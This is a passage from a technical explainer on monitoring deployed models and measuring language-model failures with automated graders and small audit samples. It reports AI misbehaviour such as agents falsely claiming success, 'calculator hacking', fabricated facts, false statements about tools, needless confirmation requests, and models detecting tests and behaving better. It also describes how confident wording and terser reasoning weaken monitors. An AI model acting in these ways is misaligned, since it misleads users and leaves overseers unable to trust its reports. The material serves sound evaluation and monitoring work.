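The limit should come from the safety claim. If the claim is an error rate below 3% and the reference rate is 1.7%, the operator can tolerate a rise of at most 1.3 percentage points, and less if the reference rate is uncertain. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also works with an absolute limit, such as an accuracy of 80%. A rule that allows the model to be one percentage point worse than at the last check is dangerous, because the error rate could rise from 1.7% to 5.7% in four checks without raising an alarm.

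A smaller margin makes the suitability filter stricter but makes it harder for a good model to pass. An unchanged model passes only about 5% of the time with a margin of zero, and about 99% of the time with the three-point margin and sample sizes in the example above. With 100 operational cases instead of 1,000, the 99% falls to about 43%.

The window is the period or number of cases that each decision covers. Larger windows can reveal smaller declines but take longer to fill. A clinic with ten patients a day would need five days to collect 50 cases and 20 days to collect 200. Nguyen and colleagues warn that small windows give noisier results, and that staff who receive too many alerts may tire of them.

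Averaging everything since deployment has a different drawback: it is slow to reveal a recent rise in errors. Suppose that a model's error rate is 2% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 6%. With the same number of cases each week, the overall average takes 17 weeks to pass 3%, even before any allowance for uncertainty. To detect the change sooner, the operator can start a new test every week, keep the old ones running and respond to the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee. With $\delta$ at 5%, false alarms are only guaranteed to be at least 20 weeks apart on average. Raising that to at least 200 weeks would require lowering $\delta$ to 0.5%.

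### What to do when an alarm goes off

An alarm raised without labels does not show whether performance has really fallen or, if it has, why. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes two possible responses: stopping deployment and starting to retrain or fine-tune the model. Retraining immediately is often a mistake, since the cause may be a fault that engineers can repair, such as a failed table join. If the pipeline's records show a fault, engineers can use Leest and colleagues' replay method to estimate how much performance each repair would recover.

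If mistakes can injure people, the operator should reduce the risk before investigating. The operator of the pedestrian detector could suspend the evening service and keep the daytime one, where the error rate is still 1%. If no part of the operation is safe to keep, the operator can switch to a simpler system or to human judgement. If a short delay would do little harm, the operator can first label a sample of recent cases to check whether performance has really fallen.

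Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log D3M's alerts for regular review by the staff or committees that oversee their models. Regular review suits a slow decline in a model that only advises doctors, but it would be too slow for a model that controls a car's brakes. An operator can also set two alarms. A sensitive one might lead only to some extra labelling, so frequent false alarms would be tolerable. The other would need stronger evidence to trigger and would restrict the model's use at once. The operator should choose these responses in advance, when there is no pressure to explain an alarm away.

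### Why silence is weak evidence

If an alarm has low power, its silence says little about safety. Suppose that an operator thinks there is a 20% chance of a harmful shift during the year, and that the alarm has a power of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. After a year without an alarm, the chance that a harmful shift has occurred is still

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.52}{0.2 \times 0.52 + 0.8 \times 0.98} \approx 12\%.$$

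With a power of 99%, it would be about 0.3%.

Power also depends on the kind of change. The suitability filter, D3M and Amoukou and colleagues' method use only the inputs and the model's responses to them, so none can detect a change that affects only the correct answers, such as a revision of diagnostic criteria. The filter could return "suitable" after such a change.

An operator can measure the alarm's power to detect a particular change by simulating that change with labelled reference data. For the pedestrian detector, the operator could draw many batches in which half the images were taken at night and count how often the alarm goes off. If it goes off for 95 of 100 such batches, a month without an alarm is good evidence that night images have not risen to half of the total, but it is not evidence about other changes, such as fog or a new camera.

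## Re-evaluating language models with automated graders

The methods so far assume that each case has one correct answer, even if nobody has recorded it. An image either contains a pedestrian or it doesn't. But if someone asks a chatbot how to word a complaint to a landlord, there are too many acceptable replies for an answer key to list. Safety often depends on a property of the whole reply, such as whether it invents a law or encourages the user to threaten the landlord. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, but these probabilities can be high even when the advice is false or harmful.

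People can judge such replies but cannot read millions of them, so operators use a *grader*, a model that judges another model's outputs. The grader follows a *rubric*, a written description of what counts as a failure. For example, a rubric might cover replies in which the chatbot pretends to be working on a task in the background. The grader answers yes or no for each reply, so the operator can count the failures. The rubric has to stay fixed between measurements, because a stricter wording would raise the count even if the replies had not changed.

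### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's verdict is a label, and it can be wrong. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If a share $\theta$ of all outputs are failures, the grader flags a share

$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

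The same calculation gave the share of positive patients under label shift. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate prevalence from an imperfect test.

Suppose a grader flags 3% of a chatbot's replies, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies. The true failure rate is then

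$$\frac{3\% - 2\%}{80\% - 2\%} = 1.3\%.$$

If the false positive rate is 2.5% instead of 2%, the estimated true failure rate falls from 1.3% to 0.6%. An error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate can therefore double or halve the estimate. The true positive rate matters much less here. If it is 70% instead of 80%, the estimate rises only from 1.3% to 1.5%.

The difference arises because failures are rare. Of 100,000 replies, about 1,280 are failures, and the grader flags roughly 1,030 of these. It also flags 2% of the 98,720 acceptable replies, or about 1,970, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A small mistake in the true positive rate has $\theta/(1-\theta)$ times the effect of an equal mistake in the false positive rate, or about 1/77 of the effect in this example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives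 the same imbalance for a related estimator.

To measure the false positive rate, people have to label some of the outputs the grader has judged. With 500 acceptable replies, a rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the half-point in the example. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take nearly 20,000 acceptable replies.

With too few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines language models that recommend items and a grader that checks whether each item is in the catalogue. For the MovieLens collection, people had found only three recommendations from outside the catalogue, so one of the grader's error rates depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits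 of an assignment, uses the corrected figure only as a sensitivity check. Its main results are the violations verified by software alone and the uncorrected total, which also includes the verdicts of a grader that flags too much.

An operator who only needs to compare the failure rate with a limit $\alpha$ can convert the limit instead, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does:

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

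To support a claim of "below 1%", the grader in the example may flag at most 2.8% of replies, so a flagged rate of 3% is too high. If the grader's false positive rate is 2.5%, the limit rises to 3.3% and a flagged rate of 3% is below it, so the verdict on the safety claim depends on the same half-point difference in the false positive rate.

### Bounds instead of exact error rates

Sometimes an operator can defend only limits on the grader's error rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what follows from such limits. If the grader flags a share $p$ of outputs, catches at least a share $a$ of failures and correctly passes at least a share $b$ of acceptable outputs, then

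$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{p + b - 1}{b}\right\} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p}{a}\right\}.$$

Suppose the operator knows only that the grader catches at least 70% of failures and wrongly flags at most 2.5% of acceptable replies. If it flags 3% of all replies, the true failure rate is between 0.5% and 4.3%. The rate is 0.5% if the grader catches every failure and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable replies, and 4.3% if it catches only 70% of failures and wrongly flags nothing. The operator could therefore claim that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is below 2%.

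These limits have to come from evidence other than the graders' answers, usually a comparison with human labels on similar outputs. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that, without such evidence, the graders' answers are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100%, because the answers might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that graders flag failures at least as often as acceptable outputs does not narrow this range, because they could still flag both equally often.

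Asking a second grader helps less than one might expect, because language models share many errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept a share

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

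If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims will be accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 3.7%.

A common remedy is to choose graders from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. With one readout method, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell.

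Evaluators can prove that two models share some errors without using any labels. They show each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims in the same six of 100 pairs, they share at least six errors. They may share more, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself, so this test misses its error.

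### Failures that the rubric leaves out

A correction for grader error covers only the failures that the rubric describes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of test conversations, reviewers who read the full transcripts found nine recurring problems, of which the automated check had caught two. In another, the check flagged none of 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No formula can correct such a result, because a check that never flags anything has true and false positive rates of zero, and the correction then divides zero by zero.

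The grader in this system had detected more than these figures suggest. It noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or basket contents. But its rubric had only three headings, for customer intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use any of the three scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

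The zero therefore mainly reflects the rubric and the software around it, and is little evidence of how well a language model can recognise defects. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across all batches were in areas for which the rubric had no heading, such as keeping track of the basket or reacting to an allergy. An operator can find such gaps only by reading some complete conversations without using the rubric.

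### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Grader error does less damage when an operator compares two measurements made with the same grader. OpenAI relies on such a comparison to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is the *prefix*.
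2. Remove the old model's reply and have the candidate model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
4. Freeze a grader for each category and count how many replies it flags. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is a re-evaluation of a deployed model without new human labels.

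Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team improved its simulation after the model's release, then froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

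The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary chats and may differ from those in business use or in long tasks that use many tools.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

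For categories whose measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's earlier method, which tests models on prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past, did so in seven (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where its prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change.

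Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation's lead was much narrower. It was right 20 times and the earlier method 16 times.

OpenAI registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The results did not support this, as the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Many rates had hardly changed, which made the simple assumption hard to beat. The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the earlier method's rate estimates. The forecasts frozen in advance supported this (p = 0.006, against the usual limit of 0.05). The team later corrected an error that had made the earlier method look worse, and the p-value rose to 0.047. Because the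 correction came after the team had seen the outcomes, Williams and colleagues do not call the final result confirmatory. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about three of 100,000 replies, and their search found none.

The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
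|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 21 times too low and was wrong about the direction of change.

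To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own live conversations. Because the model and the prefixes were the same as in real use, any difference in rates could only come from the simulated environment or chance. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the software that serves real users, and has since addressed this.

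Tools are still hard to simulate, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model should not act on live systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, another language model simulated the tools' responses, and a judge model compared the simulated runs with real ones. When the simulator had only basic information, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

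OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 and notes that its method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Angell, Singhal and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight the results (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling from the model itself.

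Real prefixes also make tests harder for a model to detect, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it does with users. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, the model labelled 5.1% of simulated ones, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations as tests.

One measurement after release is not enough, because the flagged rate for a typical category varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models. The cause is uncertain, since users' requests change over time and OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions.

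#### What the same graders cannot reveal

The same graders judged the forecasts and the outcomes. This makes the two rates comparable, but comparing them would not reveal an error common to both. Suppose a model makes false statements about its tools in 500 of 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 40% of them. The forecast and the measured outcome could both be 200, so the forecast would look perfect even though the true count is 500.

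False positives could remain hidden in the same way. The graders flagged unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7 of 100,000 live replies, so they wrongly flag at most about 0.004% of acceptable replies, far below the 2% in the earlier example. But real failures are so rare that even this error rate could account for every flag. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, and they acknowledge that the procedures behind the reported rates may be imperfect. Measuring the error in these rates would require labels from another source, such as people who read a sample of flagged and unflagged replies.

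### Agents that wrongly report success

Graders have particular trouble with *false success*, in which an agent says it has completed a task when it has not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied this in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs with eight model families. Software compared the final state of each database with the state the task required. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those.

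When each method flagged 10% of runs, the best grader found 13% of the false successes and a small classifier trained on labelled runs found 72%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so people would still have to check the flagged runs.

The gap is smaller than these percentages suggest. Advani's other figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the grader's test. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect grader can find only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the proportion of false successes. It was 0.64 for the best grader and 0.83 for the classifier, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The grader was still poor, since flagging 10% of runs at random would have found 10% of the false successes.

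The graders tended to treat confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. They gave higher failure scores to agents that reported failure than to agents that falsely reported success. Removing the closing message or supplying the full task description hardly helped. On AppWorld, a second benchmark, the graders received only the agents' software commands, and long sequences of commands misled them. The classifier learned a more useful pattern there, in which an agent reads data several times, changes nothing and then reports success. The classifier's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best grader.

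The classifier is not a permanent solution either. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the classifier and the graders in about 20% to 25% of cases.

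It is often better to check the record itself. If an agent says it has issued a refund, software can look for the refund in the database, and the result doesn't depend on how confident the agent's message sounds. Advani recommends such checks where mistakes would have serious consequences. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect the result, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail. This suggests that checking the result helps, but the evidence comes from a single domain that differs from the other two in other ways.

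### Stopping a conversation before it ends

A grader can also score output while the model is still producing it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a second model to give a safety score after each step, such as a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a threshold $\lambda$, and the operator can then stop the output or pass it to a person.

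The operator sets this threshold with conversations that people have labelled as safe. Write $n$ for their number, $\hat R(\lambda)$ for the share of them that would trigger an alarm, and $\varepsilon$ for the permitted false-alarm rate. The operator chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

With 199 safe conversations and a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, at most nine may trigger an alarm. The operator finds the lowest score in each conversation, sorts these 199 values and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest. The limit applies to whole conversations, however many steps they have, and holds on average over the sets of labelled conversations that the operator might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit with a chosen probability, but its threshold is lower and catches fewer unsafe outputs.

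How many unsafe conversations the monitor catches depends on the quality of the scores, and a limit on false alarms does not guarantee that it catches them. With a scoring model trained for the specific kind of harm, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs. With Llama Guard, a general safety model, it caught fewer than 80% of the conversations in which people had provoked harmful replies. On mathematical problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when it used a specialised scoring model, but only about half when it used the word probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions. Schirmer and colleagues' method can set the threshold to limit missed detections instead, but a weak score then leads to many false alarms.

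Both guarantees require the labelled conversations to come from the same distribution as the live ones. If users start asking more medical questions and the scoring model gives low scores to harmless medical answers, the false-alarm rate can rise well above 5%.

### What to recheck after a change

If a provider updates the model behind a grader, or the operator edits the rubric, the operator should run the old and new graders on the same stored outputs. If the old one flags 3% and the new one 3.6%, the difference comes from the grader, and a chart that joins the two sets of results would show a false rise in failures. The new grader also needs its own true and false positive rates, which the operator can measure on outputs that people have already labelled. Any alarm threshold based on the old grader's scores needs resetting.

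A grader can make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's. Suppose the grader from the first example flags 3% of the old model's replies and 3.3% of the new model's. If we correct both figures using the grader's error rates on the old model, the failure rate appears to rise from 1.3% to 1.7%. But if the new model's style raises the grader's false positive rate to 2.5%, the new model's true failure rate is 1.0%, which makes it safer than the old model.

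*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal with real models. On biology questions, the difference between a grader's true and false positive rates was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring this difference separately for each model, because the correction divides by it, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

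A grader that relies on a model's written reasoning may miss more failures when a new model writes less of its reasoning down. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious misalignment flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did. If a grader that depends on this reasoning now catches 40% of failures instead of 80%, the number of correct flags would halve even if the model's behaviour had not improved. The published figures do not show whether this happened with Astra. Finding out requires measuring the grader's true positive rate on Astra's outputs.

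**New traffic.** A grader's error rates are averages over a mix of inputs, like the pedestrian detector's. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies in short chats and 6% in long ones. If long chats grow from 20% to 30% of the total, its false positive rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. The flagged rate then rises from 3% to 3.5% even if the chatbot fails as often as before, and the old correction would show failures rising from 1.3% to 1.9%.

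The differences between kinds of input can be much larger. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader was wrong in 2.3% of cases for MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. An operator therefore needs a separate error rate for each main kind of traffic, and new labels when traffic appears that the old labels don't cover. As with radiologists' reports, people should supply those labels before they see the model's verdict. The labelling form in the recommender study showed the verdict, so the grader's true error rates may be higher.

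## Using a small number of new labels

If people label a random sample of cases from current operation, the share of failures in the sample estimates the current failure rate. The operator does not need to assume whether covariate shift, label shift or concept shift has occurred. However, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate, especially when failures are rare.

### What a random audit sample can show

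Suppose people label $n$ random cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 failure-free cases, the operator can claim a rate below 1%. A claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 failure-free cases, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes per case. Every failure found raises the number:

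| Failures found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 91,500 |

The operator has to fix the sample size in advance, because labelling until the limit falls below the target makes a wrong claim more likely, just as repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Even a good model can easily fail such an audit. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the claimed rate, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure.

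Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that an audit that finds no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. They cite a test that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900. Measuring a rate takes far more labels than bounding it, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the rate. A standard error of a tenth of the rate requires about 100 failures, so if 1 case in 10,000 fails, people would have to label about a million cases.

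### Choosing which cases to label

Labelling the cases where a failure seems most likely can overstate the failure rate. Suppose a model handles 100,000 cases in a month and is unsure about 10,000 of them. It fails on 10% of the unsure cases and 0.4% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 1.36%. If people label 500 of the unsure cases, they find about 50 failures, and the operator might conclude that the overall rate is 10%. *Active Testing* (2021) warns of this bias when people label the cases on which a model is least certain, and removes it by reweighting.

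In *stratified sampling*, the operator divides the cases into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose people label 250 unsure cases and 250 others, and find 25 failures in the first group and one in the second. Each labelled unsure case represents 40 cases and each of the others represents 360, which gives

$$\frac{25 \times 40 + 1 \times 360}{100{,}000} = 1.36\%.$$

The standard error is about 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for 500 cases drawn at random from the whole month. A random sample would need about 810 labels to match that precision. But the estimate depends heavily on the one failure among the confident cases, and if people had found no failures there, it would have been 1.0%. The most precise split would put only about 170 of the 500 labels in the unsure group, because the confident cases make up nine-tenths of the total.

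*Active sampling* gives every case its own probability of being labelled and weights each labelled case by one divided by that probability. The operator of an audit sets these probabilities and so knows them exactly, whereas the lender in the earlier example has to estimate them. None may be zero, and very small ones are risky because one failure with a weight of several thousand can dominate the estimate.

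### Combining labels with machine judgements

Labels can also correct a grader that has judged every case. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the average of the grader's judgements and adds the average correction found on the labelled cases:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} (y_i - g_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the grader flags case $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if a person finds a failure, $N$ is the total number of cases and $n$ is the number of labelled cases. If the labelled cases are a random sample, the estimate is correct on average, no matter how inaccurate the grader is. Unlike a correction based on stored error rates, the estimate uses the grader's mistakes on current cases.

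Suppose a chatbot fails in 1.8% of a very large number of replies, and people label a random sample of 500. Grader A wrongly flags 1.6% of all replies and misses failures in 0.4%, so it flags 3.0%. In a typical sample, people find eight false alarms and two misses. The average correction is $(2-8)/500 = -1.2\%$, which lowers the estimate to 1.8%. Grader B wrongly flags 0.4% of all replies and misses failures in 0.2%, so it flags 2.0%, and its average correction is −0.2%.

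Both estimates are correct on average, but their precision depends on how much the corrections vary. With a share $a$ of false alarms and a share $m$ of misses, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a + m - (m-a)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 0.63 percentage points for grader A and 0.35 for grader B. Labels alone give 0.59, so using grader A makes the estimate slightly worse. Grader A judges 98% of replies correctly, but a grader that never flags anything would judge 98.2% correctly. When failures are this rare, the simple formula helps only if the grader makes fewer mistakes than there are failures.

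Weighting the grader's judgements makes even grader A useful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the judgements by a weight $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the simple formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight its variance is no higher than with labels alone. The best weight is about 0.46 for grader A and 0.80 for grader B.

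| Method, with 500 labels | Standard error (points) | Random labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.59 | 500 |
| Grader A, simple formula | 0.63 | 445 |
| Grader A, best weight | 0.48 | 770 |
| Grader B, simple formula | 0.35 | 1,470 |
| Grader B, best weight | 0.32 | 1,700 |

In practice, the operator has to estimate the best weight, often from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that this helps only if the machine judgements correlate strongly enough with the true labels. Its rule of thumb for $n$ labels is a correlation of at least

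$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/2 - 2}},$$

which is 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.06 for 500. Grader A's correlation is 0.59, well above both. But the rule comes from bell-shaped data, and a sample with only nine failures says less about the correlation than 500 bell-shaped measurements would.

The operator can also calculate in advance how many labels are needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this, and shows that an uninformative grader leaves the usual sample size unchanged. If there are many unlabelled cases and the weight is well chosen, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the required number of labels by $1-\rho^2$. For a standard error of 0.3 points, the chatbot's operator would need about 1,960 labels without a grader, 1,270 with grader A and 580 with grader B.

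#### Accepting some bias when labels are very few

With very few labels, an unbiased estimate can be so imprecise that a slightly biased one is closer to the truth. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate together with the grader's true and false positive rates, but keep those two rates within ranges calculated from the labelled cases. If a grader caught seven of nine labelled failures, for example, they keep its true positive rate between about 57% and 87%. These ranges are 75% intervals, so they sometimes exclude the real value, which biases the estimate.

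In tests, the method's mean squared error was up to roughly 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version with separate error rates for different levels of grader confidence reduced mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. An operator making a safety claim would still need to allow for the bias, which can make the failure rate look too low.

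#### Active labelling with several graders

Active sampling and prediction-powered inference fit together well. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use an estimate that, with a single grader, becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\lambda g_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \lambda g_i)\right],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that people label case $i$ and $\xi_i$ is 1 if they do. A case with a 5% chance of being labelled has its correction counted 20 times if chosen, so on average it counts once. The best probabilities are proportional to the expected size of the grader's mistake. The method also decides which graders to run on each case, since a better grader costs more and leaves less money for labels.

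One test imitated the monitoring of a hospital tool that summarises patients' laboratory results. Two language models of different sizes judged whether each summary matched the patient's record. The correct answers came from deliberately altering some of the records, not from clinicians. Across 47 combinations of dataset, cost and budget, including tests on income and bank marketing data, the method's confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than those from labels alone at the same cost, a reduction that would otherwise take roughly 56% more labels. The simple formula with the cheaper model gave intervals 5.3% wider than labels alone.

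The comparison leaves out the labelled cases that Brawand and colleagues used to set up the method. Labelling these cases might cancel the whole saving for an operator who audits a model once, but an operator who audits it every month could spread that work over many audits. The set-up can also become outdated after a shift, and in the researchers' first tests, redoing it with a smaller fresh sample did not consistently help.

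### Monitoring with a steady trickle of labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* puts the weighted estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm, which otherwise uses only labelled cases. At each step, the monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The alarm still depends on the average error rate since monitoring began. The monitor may adjust the weight over time, but only using past data, because using the current labels could bias the estimate. The limit on false alarms then holds without any assumption about the quality of the machine judgements.

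The improvement in speed was modest. When the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, the average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm went off at about step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone, while a method without labels raised no alarm in the period tested. For a language model that began to receive harder questions, the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm went off at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. Better graders led to earlier alarms. With adaptive weights, the alarm went off at step 509 on average with a small grader and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Unless stated otherwise, these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for an alarm that stops a service.

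Part of the delay in any such scheme is simply waiting for the next label. If people label one case in 100 and the model deteriorates immediately after a label, the operator must wait 99 cases for any new evidence. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that no clever schedule avoids this wait if it decides when to label using only earlier labels. For a labelling rate $b$, the worst-case delay is at least about

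$$\frac{\ln A}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{b}, \qquad h(r) = r\ln\frac{r}{\tau} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted error rate, $r$ the new one, and $A$ is larger when false alarms must be rarer. If the error rate rises to 8% against a limit of 3%, and the chance of a false alarm within $m$ cases may be at most $m/1000$, the first term is about 230 cases. Labelling 1% of cases adds another 100. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so these figures are only a guide.

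Inputs are available for every case, so they can shorten the wait. Cao's monitor compares blocks of recent inputs with the reference data and requests every label while the two look different. The alarm uses only labels, so a harmless change in the inputs does not count as evidence of failure. In a test with American census data, the average inputs shifted by a similar amount from California to Washington, DC and from California to South Dakota, but only the shift to South Dakota raised the error rate. A model trained in California had an error rate of 17.1% there, 14.9% in Washington, DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

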